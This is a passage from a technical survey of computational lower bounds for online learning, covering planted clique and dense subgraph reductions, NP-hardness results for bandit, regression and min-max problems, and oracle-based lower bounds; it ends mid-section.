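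In *A generalised log-determinant regularizer for online semi-definite programming and its applications*, Liu, Moridomi and colleagues (2020) adapted the regularizer to remove a logarithmic factor from a bound on the number of mistakes in online matrix completion, the task of predicting missing entries of a matrix. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) applies it to bandit problems in which an adversary corrupts the feedback.

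### The planted clique problem

The planted clique problem compares two distributions over graphs with m vertices:

- Under the null distribution, each pair of vertices has an edge with probability 1/2, independently of all other pairs.
- Under the planted distribution, we generate a graph in the same way, pick k vertices at random and add every missing edge between them, so that they form a clique.

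The detection task is to tell which distribution produced a given graph. The recovery task is to find the k vertices.

A random graph with m vertices almost never contains a clique with noticeably more than 2 log₂ m vertices (about 66 for a graph with 10 billion vertices). An algorithm with unlimited time can therefore detect any clique clearly larger than that by searching for it. A somewhat faster method checks every set of about 2 log₂ m vertices and, for each one that is a clique, looks at the vertices connected to all its members. This takes m^O(log m) time, which is quasi-polynomial and grows faster than any polynomial.

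Much larger cliques are easy to find because their members have more neighbors. A typical vertex has about m/2 neighbors, with a standard deviation of √m/2, and belonging to the clique adds about k/2. In a graph with 10 billion vertices, the standard deviation is 50,000. A clique of 10,000 vertices adds only about 5,000 neighbors to each member, so counting neighbors does not reveal it.

More refined methods find cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √m, but they take longer for smaller fractions. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, give the best known tradeoff. For cliques of 0.152√m vertices, their randomized algorithm takes about m^3.25 steps, compared with m^4 for earlier methods. Each further halving of the clique size raises the exponent by nearly 1. No known polynomial-time algorithm works when k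 grows more slowly than √m.

In the version Awasthi and colleagues use, the planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two distributions apart with probability 4/5 if k = m^(1/2−ε) for a constant ε > 0. The evidence for it comes mostly from proofs that particular kinds of algorithms fail. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) lists hardness results in other fields that rely on the conjecture, including some on finding clusters in social networks and on sparse principal component analysis.

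### From a graph to an online game

Awasthi and colleagues turned the graph into a game in which a good labeling picks out members of the clique. An online learner with low regret then gives a test for planted cliques:

1. We split the m vertices at random into n = k/10 clusters with L = 10m/k vertices each. The clusters are the items, and we number the vertices in each cluster from 1 to L to get the labels. A labeling therefore picks one vertex from every cluster.
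2. We name every pair of clusters exactly once, which takes T = n(n − 1)/2 rounds.
3. In each round, the learner picks a vertex from each of the two clusters. Its payoff is 1 if there is an edge between them and 0 if not. It then sees all the edges between the two clusters.
4. We repeat the whole game many times on the same graph, with fresh random choices by the learner, and average the total payoffs. If the average is at least 50.5% of T, the test answers "planted". Otherwise it answers "null".

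If the graph is purely random, the learner picks its two vertices before seeing any edge between their clusters, and the edges it has seen are independent of the new ones. Its expected payoff is therefore 1/2 in every round, no matter how long it computes. By Hoeffding's inequality, its total payoff exceeds T/2 + 2.5√T with probability at most e^(−12.5), or about four in a million. For large T, this bound is below the threshold of 50.5% of T.

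Suppose the graph contains a planted clique. A cluster has ten clique vertices on average, and the probability that it has none is at most e^(−10), or about 0.00005. With a probability of more than 99.9%, at least 80% of the clusters contain a clique vertex. Labeling each of these clusters with one of its clique vertices gives a payoff of 1 for every pair of them, which is about 0.8² = 64% of all pairs. This estimate is cautious, because usually nearly all clusters contain a clique vertex and the total payoff is almost T.

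The learner's expected payoff is the best labeling's payoff minus the regret, so it is at least 64% of T minus the regret. If the regret is clearly below 13% of T, the learner's payoff exceeds the threshold and the test detects the clique.

For example, suppose the graph has 10 billion vertices and the clique has 10,000. The game then has 1,000 clusters of 10 million vertices each and lasts 499,500 rounds. On a random graph, any learner's average payoff is almost certainly below 251,600, which is under the test's threshold of about 252,250. With a planted clique, some labeling almost certainly earns at least 319,600. Hedge's regret is at most about 63,450, so it would earn at least 256,150 and pass the test. But Hedge would need a weight for each of 10^7,000 labelings.

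Awasthi and colleagues repeat the game because a single run of a randomized learner could give a misleading result. One of them, Kevin Lai, describes a version that needs only one run in his master's thesis, *Label Optimal Regret Bounds for Online Local Learning* (2015). It uses fewer clusters, so every cluster almost certainly contains a clique vertex, and it counts losses instead of payoffs. In the planted case, the best labeling then has no loss, so a learner with low regret has a small expected loss. By Markov's inequality, its actual loss is rarely more than ten times that expectation. On a random graph, any learner almost certainly loses at least T/4.

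The test uses only the learner's total payoff, not the vertices it picked. The theorem therefore covers improper learners, whose picks for the same cluster may change from round to round. This freedom lets a learner do better than every cut in online max-cut, but it does not help on a random graph, where each round's payoff is a fresh coin flip whatever the learner picks. Assos and colleagues use the same test in their 2026 lower bound, with a hypergraph instead of a graph.

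### How the exponent depends on the clique size

Suppose an efficient learner has regret of order √(nL^β T) for some β between 0 and 1. The test works if this regret is much smaller than T for large graphs. Since T is about n²/2, this holds when L^β grows more slowly than n.

With k = m^(1/2−ε), the number of items n is m^(1/2−ε)/10, and the number of labels L is 10m^(1/2+ε). Comparing the exponents of m gives β(1/2 + ε) < 1/2 − ε, or

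β < (1/2 − ε)/(1/2 + ε).

If cliques of size m^(1/2−ε) are hard to detect, no efficient learner can guarantee regret of order √(nL^β T) for β below a threshold that depends on ε. This threshold approaches 1 as ε approaches 0, so if detection is hard for every ε > 0, no efficient learner can guarantee such regret for any β below 1.

| Clique size that is hard to detect | Excluded regret: √(nL^β T) for all β below |
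|---|---|
| m^0.49 | 0.96 |
| m^0.45 | 0.82 |
| m^0.4 | 0.67 |
| m^0.25 | 0.33 |
| m^0.1 | 0.11 |

The last row is already enough to establish a computational gap, because log L grows more slowly than any power of L. No efficient learner can match Hedge if cliques of size m^0.1 are hard to detect, which is a much weaker assumption than the full conjecture. In particular, under this assumption no efficiently computable regularizer on Christiano's matrices reaches √(nT log L). The stronger forms of the conjecture are needed only to show that √(nLT) is close to the best possible rate.

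### The number of rounds before a learner predicts well

In the hard instances, n is smaller than L and T is less than n²/2, so the bound √(nLT) is larger than T. The bound is therefore trivial, because regret cannot exceed T when payoffs are between 0 and 1. In the example with 10 billion vertices, √(nLT) is about 71 million, while the game has only 499,500 rounds.

The gap is therefore in how many rounds a learner needs to predict well. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hedge's bound falls below T after about (n ln L)/2 rounds, or about 8,100 in the example. The bound for Christiano's algorithm falls below T only after on the order of nL rounds, or about 10 billion, so every pair of clusters would have to come up about 20,000 times. By the lower bound, no efficient learner does noticeably better than coin flips on these instances in a game with one round per pair, although Hedge's average regret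 per round approaches zero as the graph grows.

The product nL is the number of vertices, m, and T is about k²/200. Christiano's algorithm therefore starts to have a useful guarantee when k² reaches some constant times m. The planted clique problem also becomes easy at this scale. If we use his algorithm as the learner in the reduction, we get a polynomial-time test that detects cliques of some constant times √m vertices. An efficient learner with much lower regret would detect smaller cliques.

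The theorem rules out only guarantees of order √(nL^β T) that hold for all n, L and T. If L is much larger than n, treating every pair of items as a separate game gives a better bound than √(nLT). The two bounds match up to a logarithmic factor when L is about n, and the hard instances come close to this case as ε approaches 0.

A learner could also start slowly and catch up later. For example, regret of order nL + √(nT ln L) would be consistent with the theorem, because nL is larger than T in all the hard instances. When T is well above nL²/ln L, such a learner would do about as well as Hedge. The reduction does not settle whether an efficient learner of this kind exists.

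The hardness result also doesn't rule out better algorithms for problems with more structure. In the hard instances, the payoffs for a pair of clusters form an arbitrary table of L² zeros and ones, but when the learner ranks teams, the payoff depends only on which team is ranked higher. Online local learning with n labels gives regret of order √(n²T) for ranking, while the earlier matrix learner of Hazan and colleagues uses this structure to get much lower regret.

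### Planted dense subgraphs and slower learners

The planted clique conjecture implies little about learners that take more than polynomial time. Let N be the largest of n, L and T. The reduction takes polynomial time, so a learner that ran in time N^o(log N) with regret of order √(nL^β T) for some β below 1 would give a faster planted clique algorithm than any now known. A learner that ran in time N^O(log N) would not contradict what is believed about planted cliques, because searching through small sets of vertices already finds them in similar time.

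Awasthi and colleagues therefore gave a second lower bound, based on the planted dense subgraph problem. Under the null distribution, every pair of the m vertices has an edge with probability p. Under the planted distribution, pairs within a random set of k vertices have an edge with a higher probability q instead. Planted clique is the case with p = 1/2 and q = 1, but here both probabilities shrink as the graph grows. The conjecture says that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the distributions apart with probability 4/5 if

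p = m^(−α), k = m^(1/2−ε′) and q = k^(−α−ε),

for positive constants α ≤ 1/2, ε and ε′ for which q grows much larger than p.

The choice of q comes from *Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010), which defines the log-density of a graph as the logarithm of its average number of neighbors per vertex, divided by the logarithm of its number of vertices. The random graph has log-density 1 − α. If the planted subgraph has a higher log-density, the paper's algorithm detects it in polynomial time by counting small structures.

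For example, suppose p = m^(−1/3), which gives a log-density of 2/3. Three vertices then have m · p³ = 1 common neighbor on average, and almost certainly no three vertices have more than order log m. But in a subgraph with k vertices and log-density 2/3 + ε, some triple of vertices has at least k^ε common neighbors, so we can detect the subgraph by checking all triples.

In the conjecture, the planted subgraph has log-density 1 − α − ε, slightly lower than the surrounding graph's. It still has far more edges than a typical set of k vertices, but these counts no longer reveal it. Counting each vertex's neighbors fails too, because random variation in the surrounding graph hides the extra edges. The fastest known algorithm, also by Bhaskara and colleagues, takes time 2^(m^Θ(ε)), which is much more than quasi-polynomial time.

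The reduction uses the same clusters and payoffs. On a random graph, any learner earns about pT. With a planted subgraph, a labeling that picks its vertices earns about 0.64qT or more, which is much larger than pT when the graph is large. The threshold is now about 0.32qT, and the test works if the learner's regret is small compared with qT. This is a stricter requirement than before, because q approaches 0. Up to constants, L^β must now grow more slowly than q²n, so the excluded exponents are all those with

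β < (1 − 2α − 2ε) · (1/2 − ε′)/(1/2 + ε′).

If α, ε and ε′ all approach 0, the limit is again 1. For example, α = 0.04, ε = 0.01 and ε′ = 0.02 exclude every β below 0.83. But the graphs in this proof must be extremely large. With these values, q/p is m^0.016, only about 1.4 for a graph with 10 billion vertices.

If a learner ran in time 2^(N^o(1)) and had regret of order √(nL^β T) for some β below 1, we could detect planted dense subgraphs in time 2^(m^o(1)), much faster than any known algorithm. The time bound 2^(N^o(1)) includes all quasi-polynomial learners. The conjecture as stated covers only polynomial time, so ruling them out requires the stronger assumption that the known running time is close to the best possible.

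The planted dense subgraph conjecture is a separate assumption from planted clique. *Detection of Dense Subhypergraphs by Low-Degree Polynomials* (2023) notes that existing reductions between such problems assume the edge probabilities p and q are of the same order, so they provide no evidence of hardness when the orders differ. The paper shows that a broad class of algorithms based on low-degree polynomials fails in that case. Researchers had already relied on similar assumptions to design a public-key encryption scheme and to argue that some financial derivatives are hard to price.

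Neither lower bound rules out every learner faster than Hedge. For instance, a learner that takes time 2^√N might have lower regret than Christiano's algorithm. Awasthi and colleagues suggested looking for one by keeping probabilities for larger groups of items as well as pairs, but they did not know which regularizer would work.

### Three or more items per round

Online local learning can be extended to let the adversary name r items in each round. Hedge's regret is still of order √(nT log L), but efficient learners do much worse. For r = 4, the simplest approach is to treat every pair of items as a single item with L² labels and use the algorithm for pairs, which gives regret of order √(n²T) when the number of labels is fixed. For general r, the bound is √(n^⌈r/2⌉ T), where ⌈r/2⌉ is r/2 rounded up.

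Lai also describes Christiano's argument, based on planted constraint satisfaction problems, that this may be hard to improve. In these problems, someone picks a secret assignment of values to n variables and generates random constraints on r variables each, all of which the assignment satisfies. Each constraint can serve as a round of the game, with a payoff of 1 for satisfying it. The secret assignment earns the full payoff, so a learner with regret of order √(cT) earns nearly the full payoff once T is much larger than c. It would earn less on constraints generated without a secret assignment, so it would solve the planted problem with about c constraints.

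The best known efficient algorithms need about n^(r/2) constraints, which is a million for n = 1,000 and r = 4. For even r, this matches the regret of the grouping method. For r = 3, grouping gives regret of √(n²T), but the argument suggests only that √(n^1.5 T) may be a barrier. Christiano also showed that a standard family of semidefinite relaxations, the Lasserre hierarchy, cannot achieve regret below √(n^(r/2) T) with a constant number of levels.

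### Average-case and worst-case assumptions

All these lower bounds assume that random instances are hard. Awasthi and colleagues asked whether a worst-case assumption, such as NP-hardness or the Unique Games Conjecture, could be used instead. Randomness seems to help because it guarantees that every learner, proper or improper, earns about T/2 when there is no clique. On a worst-case graph, an improper learner could earn a high payoff even if no labeling does, as on the triangle, so we could not use its payoff to determine whether a good labeling exists.

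## 2016 to 2026: regret bounds that would solve NP-hard problems

The lower bounds for some games rest on NP-hardness rather than the hardness of random instances. In the simplest of these games, the learner must play decisions that would solve the hard problem. In others, the learner sees so little of each example that improper predictions cannot help.

### Repeating one instance

Suppose a platform has U users and K content creators. Each day it hires creators whose total fees fit a budget B, assigns each user to one of them, and then sees how satisfied each user was on a scale from 0 to 1. Each user has a fixed average satisfaction with each creator, which the platform does not know in advance. Ben-Porat, Keinan and Torkan studied this game in *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (2026). With unlimited computing time, a learner can have regret of order U√(KT log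 T) over T days against the best fixed assignment, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

Finding the best assignment is hard even for a platform that knows all the averages, because the task includes the maximum coverage problem, which is to pick ℓ sets from a collection to cover as many elements as possible. In the assignment version, the users are the elements and the creators are the sets. Every creator costs 1, the budget is ℓ, and a user's satisfaction with a creator is 1 if the set contains the element and 0 otherwise. It is NP-hard to guarantee more than a 1 − 1/e fraction (about 63%) of the best coverage.

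An efficient learner with low regret would beat this factor:

1. We take one coverage instance and present it every day, with no randomness in the users' satisfaction.
2. We run the learner for T days.
3. We keep the best assignment that it played.

The best assignment is at least as good as the average one, which falls short of the optimum by Regret/T. Suppose there are 1,000 users and 100 creators, and the regret is 10,000√T. After 10,000 days, the average shortfall is 100 users. If some group of creators within the budget satisfies everyone, the learner's best assignment satisfies at least 900 of the 1,000 users, far more than 63%. Ben-Porat and colleagues conclude that every efficient learner's regret grows linearly with T unless P = NP, as long as T is polynomial in U, K and B. For randomized learners, the same argument needs NP ≠ RP.

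The problem becomes easier if users have single-peaked preferences, meaning that the creators can be ordered, for instance from politically left to right, so that each user's satisfaction rises up to a favorite creator and falls after it. The best hired creator for a user is then one of the two hired creators nearest to the favorite, one on each side. This lets dynamic programming find the optimal assignment in O(K²(U + B)) time.

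If the platform knows the order and every user's favorite, Ben-Porat and colleagues give an efficient learner with regret of order U√(TK), up to logarithmic factors. If it knows neither, their efficient learner has regret of order UKT^(2/3). An inefficient learner would still achieve regret that grows as √T, and they leave open whether an efficient one can. They show that it is NP-hard even to approximate the highest value that a given assignment could have under any single-peaked preferences that fit the data. Computing this value is a natural step in an algorithm with √T regret, so the result is evidence that achieving such regret efficiently may be hard.

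The repeated-instance argument works only if the learner's decisions are feasible solutions, so it does not apply to the matrix learner for online max-cut, whose predictions may not correspond to any cut.

### Regression with a few features

A doctor can order only a few of the many available tests for each patient, but may choose different tests for different patients. Foster, Kale and Karloff (2016), in *Online Sparse Linear Regression*, studied a game of this kind. Each example is a vector x of d features with length at most 1, and its label y is between −1 and 1. In each round:

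1. The learner picks k features and sees their values.
2. It predicts a number ŷ between −1 and 1.
3. It sees the label y, and its loss is (ŷ − y)².

The comparator is the best fixed linear rule w · x that uses at most k features, where w has length at most 1. The learner is improper, because it can use different features in every round and need not follow any linear rule.

The slow algorithm treats every set of k features as an expert. Each expert runs gradient descent on its own features, and Hedge chooses among the experts. With 100 tests and 10 per patient, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 experts. To update an expert it did not choose, the learner needs the products of pairs of features that it may not have seen. It therefore looks at k′ features, at least two more than k, and picks the extra ones at random. It divides each product of two extra features by the probability of seeing that pair.

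With 100 tests and two extra ones, this probability is 1/4,950, so the estimates are very noisy. The regret is of order (d/(k′ − k))² √(kT log d). For a fixed k, the number of experts is polynomial in d and the algorithm is efficient, so k must grow with d in the lower bound.

The lower bound uses Set Cover, the problem of covering all elements with as few sets as possible. Irit Dinur and David Steurer showed how to turn a logical formula into a collection of d sets over m elements, for any constant D, with the following properties:

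- If the formula is satisfiable, some k of the sets cover every element exactly once.
- If it is not, even D ln(d) · k sets always leave some element uncovered.

Telling these two cases apart is therefore NP-hard. Foster and colleagues turn the sets into features and the elements into examples. In each round, the reduction draws a random element and a random sign σ, either 1 or −1. Feature i is σ/√d if set i contains the element and 0 otherwise, and the label is σ/√(dk).

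If a small cover exists, a linear rule with weight 1/√k on each of its k sets has no loss. Exactly one of these sets contains the element, so the rule predicts (1/√k) · (σ/√d), which equals the label. A learner with low regret must then have a small total loss.

If no small cover exists, the features that the learner picks always miss some element. With probability at least 1/m, the reduction draws a missed element, and the learner sees only zeros. The sign is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so whatever the learner predicts, its expected loss in that case is at least 1/(dk). Its expected loss per round is therefore at least 1/(mdk).

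This loss is only polynomially small. If the learner's regret is at most p(d) · T^(1−δ) for a polynomial p and a constant δ > 0, its average regret falls below 1/(2mdk) after polynomially many rounds. The test then answers "satisfiable" if the total loss is at most T/(2mdk). With 1,000 elements, 100 sets, k = 10 and regret of 1,000√T, this takes about 4 × 10^18 rounds. The reduction is therefore impractical, but it shows that no efficient learner has regret of this form unless NP ⊆ BPP. The assumption involves BPP instead of RP because the test can err in both directions. However, NP ⊆ BPP would also imply NP = RP, because SAT solutions are easy to check.

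The hardness result depends on the limit on how many features the learner sees. If it saw all d features, online gradient descent over all linear rules of length at most 1, including the sparse ones, would have regret of order √T. The learner would not need to compute the best sparse rule in hindsight, which would still be NP-hard. With the limit, it cannot use rules that need more features than it is allowed to see. The theorem holds even if the learner can see D ln(d) times as many features as the comparator uses, for any constant D.

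The hard examples are independent draws from a single distribution, so assuming random data does not make the problem easy. Foster and colleagues asked what further conditions would make it easy. In 2017, Satyen Kale, Zohar Karnin and colleagues gave efficient algorithms with sublinear regret for data that satisfy the restricted isometry property, which roughly means that the features in any small group are nearly uncorrelated.

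### Competing with a multiple of the best loss

When matching the comparator is too hard, theorists often settle for a weaker target. The α-regret of a learner that plays x_1, …, x_T is

Σ f_t(x_t) − α Σ f_t(x*),

where f_t is the loss in round t and x* is the best fixed decision. For positive losses, α is at least 1. If α = 2, for example, low α-regret means that the learner loses at most about twice as much as the comparator. For rewards, α is at most 1, and the learner must earn almost α times the comparator's reward. In the platform game, Ben-Porat and colleagues show that an efficient learner can achieve low regret for α = 1/2. If the best assignment satisfies 900 users, this only guarantees about 450. The repeated-instance argument also rules out every α above 1 − 1/e.

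Follow-the-perturbed-leader needs an oracle that is exact or can get as close to the optimum as we like. For many NP-hard problems, the only algorithms we have approximate the optimum within a fixed factor α. *Online learning for min-max discrete problems* (Bampis, Christou and colleagues, 2019) describes how Sham Kakade, Adam Kalai and Katrina Ligett used such an algorithm for linear losses in 2009. Their learner takes a gradient step after each round, then uses the approximation algorithm to return to the feasible set. Its α-regret grows like √T, but it makes about T calls to the approximation algorithm per round on average. In 2017, Dan Garber reduced this to about log T calls, but the α-regret rose to order T^(2/3).

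Therefore, for linear losses, any factor that an efficient algorithm can achieve offline is also achievable online. This is not true of other losses.

### Min-max vertex cover

Suppose a city installs cameras at junctions so that every street has a camera at one or both ends. In graph terms, the junctions with cameras form a vertex cover. The repair time at each junction changes daily, and the city's loss each day is the longest repair time among its cameras.

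The problem is easy for any single day, since we can check each possible repair time w and take the smallest for which the junctions with repair times of at most w form a cover. But Bampis and colleagues show that low regret is hard to achieve. Suppose that, for some fractions A < B, it is NP-hard to tell n-vertex graphs that have a cover of at most An vertices from those in which every cover has at least Bn. Then no efficient learner has low α-regret for any α < B/A, unless NP = RP.

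In the reduction, one random vertex has repair time 1 each day and all the others have 0. The learner's expected loss is then the fraction of vertices in its cover. For example, take a graph with 1,000 vertices, A = 0.51 and B = 0.99. If there is a cover with 510 vertices, its average loss is at most 0.51. A learner with low 1.9-regret then has an average loss of at most about 0.969, so its covers contain at most about 969 vertices on average. At least one of them must therefore have fewer than 990 vertices. A graph of the second kind has no such cover, so finding one proves that the graph is of the first kind.

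Known NP-hardness results for vertex cover rule out every α below √2. Under the Unique Games Conjecture, a hardness assumption, A can be arbitrarily close to 1/2 and B to 1, which rules out every α below 2.

An efficient learner can achieve α = 2. It gives each junction i a number x_i between 0 and 1, with x_i + x_j ≥ 1 for every street between i and j. These fractional covers form a convex set. The loss is the largest value of w_i x_i, where w_i is the repair time, and it is also convex, so online gradient descent has low regret. Each day, the city puts cameras at all junctions with x_i ≥ 1/2. Every street has at least one such end, so these junctions form a cover, and rounding at most doubles the loss. Over T days, the total loss is at most twice the comparator's plus 3W√(nT), where W is the longest repair time. With n = 100 junctions and a million days, the additional term is 0.03W per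 day.

The hardness comes from adding up many simple losses. Bampis and colleagues show this for the problem of choosing a route each day, where the loss is the delay on the route's slowest road. A route goes through n links, each with two parallel roads that stand for a variable being true or false. Each day encodes a condition on three variables, such as "x_1 and x_4 are true and x_7 is false", and every road that violates it has delay 1. The best route for a single day is easy to find, but finding the best route for all days is NP-hard because it must satisfy as many of the conditions as possible.

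### The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game consists of a graph, a set of labels and a rule for each edge. The rule pairs up the labels, so a label at one end allows exactly one label at the other. The goal is to label the vertices in a way that satisfies as many rules as possible. If some labeling satisfies every rule, we can easily find one. In a connected graph, we try each label for one vertex and let the rules determine the others. If the best labeling breaks even a few rules, these errors can spread and make the method fail.

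In 2002, Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games in which some labeling satisfies at least a 1 − ε fraction of the edges from those in which no labeling satisfies more than a δ fraction. The conjecture covers every ε and δ above 0, provided there are enough labels.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture, which the proof checker Lean has verified. The proof gives a deterministic polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the labels in the resulting games are bit strings, and each rule fixes which bits must differ between the labels at the two ends of an edge. If the formula is satisfiable, some labeling satisfies at least a 1 − ε fraction of the edges. Otherwise, no labeling satisfies more than a δ fraction. Aaronson explains in *The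 Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture implies it is NP-hard to approximate many optimization problems even slightly better than semidefinite programming does.

The proof strengthens the lower bound for min-max vertex cover. An efficient learner with low 1.9-regret would give a randomized algorithm for unique games, which were not known to be NP-hard before the proof. Such a learner would now also give a randomized algorithm for 3SAT, so it cannot exist unless NP = RP. Ruling out factors between √2 and 2 therefore needs the same assumption as ruling out factors below √2, and 2 is the exact threshold. For offline problems, Brakensiek, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* that a proof of the unique games conjecture leaves their theorem depending only on P ≠ NP.

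The proof alone does not give a worst-case lower bound for the labeling game with pairs of items, which Awasthi and colleagues had asked about. Such a bound would also require a reduction from unique games in which an improper learner cannot do well when no good labeling exists.

### Losses that are easy one at a time

In min-max vertex cover, the learner would have low regret if it could play fractional covers. The tilted convex losses of Pedramfar and colleagues are hard even though the learner can play any point in a convex set.

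The slope of a function at x predicts how much the function will change between x and another point y. For a convex function, the actual change is never below the prediction. γ-tilted convexity relaxes this. If the slope predicts an increase, the actual change must be at least γ times the prediction. If it predicts a decrease, the function can fall by up to 1/γ times the predicted amount. For example, the loss −t² − t on the interval [0, 1] has slope −1 at t = 0, which predicts a decrease of 1 by t = 1. The actual decrease is 2, so γ can be at most 1/2, and the condition does hold for γ = 1/2.

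The learner's losses are at most zero, so they work like rewards, and α is at most 1. The efficient learner with low γ-regret is a version of online gradient descent. For each loss f_t, it finds a vector g_t such that

f_t(x_t) − γ f_t(u) ≤ g_t · (x_t − u)

for every point u in the set, up to a very small error. This vector is the gradient multiplied by a number between γ and 1, which the learner finds by bisection. The usual analysis of gradient descent then bounds the sum of the right-hand sides by order √T.

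The lower bound starts from Label Cover, another graph labeling problem. The graph has left and right vertices, and each edge maps a label on its left vertex to a label for its right vertex. It is NP-hard to tell whether some labeling satisfies all the constraints or every labeling satisfies only a small fraction of them.

The learner chooses a probability distribution over labels for each left vertex. In each round, the adversary draws a right vertex v and a label b at random. Let z be the average probability with which the neighbors of v suggest b. For γ = 1/2, the loss can be −(z + z²)/2. Each such loss is easy to minimize, because the learner only needs to put as much probability as possible on labels that suggest b.

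For a fixed v, the values of z for all labels b add up to 1, so the learner's total reward at v is 1/2 plus half the sum of z² over all labels. That sum is the probability that two randomly drawn neighbors of v, with labels drawn independently, suggest the same label. If some labeling satisfies all the constraints, the suggested labels always match and the reward is 1. If every labeling satisfies only a few constraints, they rarely match, and the average reward is only slightly above 1/2, whatever distributions the learner chooses.

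A learner with low α-regret for some α above 1/2 could distinguish the two cases, so no efficient learner can achieve this unless NP = RP. For other values of γ, Pedramfar and colleagues use a function that starts with a slope close to γ. For quasiconvex losses, which roughly correspond to γ = 0, this rules out every α above 0, even though a single loss can be easy to minimize.

### Bandits in which planning is easy

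In many bandit problems, the learner knows a class of hypotheses about the rewards, and one of them is true. Planning means finding the best action for a known hypothesis. If planning is NP-hard, learning is hard too by the repeated-instance argument, because we can simulate the rewards of the known hypothesis.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies bandit problems in which a hypothesis only restricts the average outcomes of each action, and an adversary chooses outcomes within those restrictions. Regret compares the learner with the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. If the actions and outcomes are points in balls and the rewards and restrictions are linear, an efficient learner has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. But if the actions form a cube, planning is NP-hard. In the proof, the corners of the cube represent the cuts of a graph, and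 larger cuts guarantee higher rewards.

In the clique example from the same paper, learning is hard although planning is easy. Each hypothesis is a set of k vertices, and the best action is to play that set. Planning therefore only requires copying the hypothesis, which takes time of order n² for n vertices, but the learner has to find a clique on its own.

An oracle that finds a hypothesis consistent with the data would solve the clique example. Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, constructed a class in which even this is easy and learning is still hard. The learner sees the exact reward of each action it plays. There are three kinds of actions:

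- The starting action has a reward between 1/4 and 1/2, whose digits encode a 3SAT formula with n variables.
- There are 2ⁿ actions for the possible assignments of the variables. They have reward 0, except that the first satisfying assignment may have a reward of at most 1/2 that encodes a number c.
- There are 2ⁿ numbered actions. Action c has reward 1, and the others have reward 0.

For some hypotheses, there is no number c, and the starting action is the best one.

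A learner with unlimited time plays the starting action, finds the first satisfying assignment by brute force, plays it and learns c. It then plays the best action in every round, so its total regret is below 2. To do the same, an efficient learner would have to find a satisfying assignment or guess c among 2ⁿ numbers. If it does neither, it earns at most 1/2 per round and has regret of at least T/2.

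To turn an efficient learner into an algorithm for 3SAT, we encode the formula in the reward of the starting action and return a reward of 0 for every other action. We check every assignment the learner tries and stop if one satisfies the formula. If the formula is satisfiable, then for some c, a learner that finds the best action with probability 3/4 must try a satisfying assignment with probability at least 1/2. An efficient learner that does this would imply NP = RP.

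Planning, fitting a hypothesis to the data and predicting rewards don't require finding a satisfying assignment. Planning takes almost no time, because a hypothesis already contains c. Fitting the data is easy because the hypothesis without a number c fits until the learner finds a satisfying assignment or action c. The rewards of the actions that the learner plays are easy to predict because nearly all of them are 0.

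The construction encodes a lot of information in the exact digits of a reward, which even a little noise would make unreadable. Brukhim and colleagues note that the hardness does not depend on exact rewards. With constant Gaussian noise, learning a similar class takes about n² plays instead of two, and there is still no efficient learner unless NP = RP.

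## 2016 to 2026: lower bounds when offline optimization is free

Brukhim and colleagues proved that their bandit class is hard to learn even though its offline tasks are easy, assuming that NP ≠ RP. Another approach gives the learner the solution to the offline problem and counts only the steps it still needs. Because such a learner can only query the losses as a black box, the resulting lower bounds need no unproved assumption.

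### Prediction with two oracles

Hazan and Koren studied a game with N experts in which the learner does not know the losses at the start. In each round the adversary takes an action y, and expert x has a loss ℓ(x, y) between 0 and 1. The learner sees the action but has to look up the losses, using two subroutines:

- The value oracle takes an expert x and an action y and returns ℓ(x, y).
- The optimization oracle takes a weighted list of actions and returns an expert with the lowest average loss on that list.

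Each oracle call takes one step, and the learner also needs time to write down its lists. Hazan and Koren measured the total time until the average regret falls below a target ε. Hedge, which does not use the optimization oracle, takes order N/ε² time, up to logarithmic factors. They gave an algorithm that takes order √N/ε² time and proved that no algorithm can take less than order √N time in general.

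The same oracle is much more useful when the data are independent random examples. The learner can then collect on the order of log N examples, call the oracle once and keep its answer. With 10^12 experts, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 6,600 examples are enough to get within 0.1 of the best expert with 99% confidence. In the online setting, the required computation grows like √N, which is exponentially larger than log N. Blum's separation also compared online learning with learning from random examples, but it assumed that one-way functions exist.

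### Tracking past leaders

After each round, the leader is the expert with the lowest total loss so far, which the learner can find with one oracle call. If only L different experts ever lead, the learner should only have to compete with those L. Even then, following the current leader does not guarantee low regret, because its regret grows with the number of lead changes. Running Hedge over all past leaders would work, but takes about L steps per round.

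Hazan and Koren's algorithm takes a logarithmic number of steps per round. It runs many copies of multiplicative weights, each with a buffer of the k most recent leaders. In each round, a copy looks up the loss of one random expert in its buffer and multiplies it by k, which gives unbiased loss estimates, as in EXP3. The copies use different values of k and learning rates because the learner doesn't know how often the lead will change. Another copy of multiplicative weights chooses among them. The regret over T rounds is of order √(LT), up to logarithmic factors.

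This is not enough if nearly every expert leads at some point, so the learner also samples about 2√N ln T experts at random. If we rank all experts by the last round in which they lead, latest first, the sample almost certainly contains one of the top √N. Let T₀ be the last round in which this expert leads.

- Up to round T₀, the learner can compete with the experts in its sample. One of them is the leader at T₀, so low regret against the sample means low regret against everyone.
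- After round T₀, at most √N different experts lead, so tracking the leaders works.

The learner does not know T₀, so it runs both methods throughout and uses multiplicative weights to choose between them. Its average regret is at most 40 N^(1/4) ln(NT)/√T. This shrinks more slowly than Hedge's, so the learner needs more rounds but spends far less time on each. It reduces total computation only when N is very large. With 10^12 experts and ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 6 × 10^14 rounds by this bound, while Hedge needs about 1,400 rounds and 1.4 × 10^15 weight updates.

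### Hidden experts

For the lower bound, Hazan and Koren divide the N experts into √N blocks of √N experts each and pick one good expert at random from every block. The experts and the adversary's actions are both numbered from 1 to N. The loss ℓ(x, y) is 0 if experts x and y are both good and x ≥ y, and 1 otherwise.

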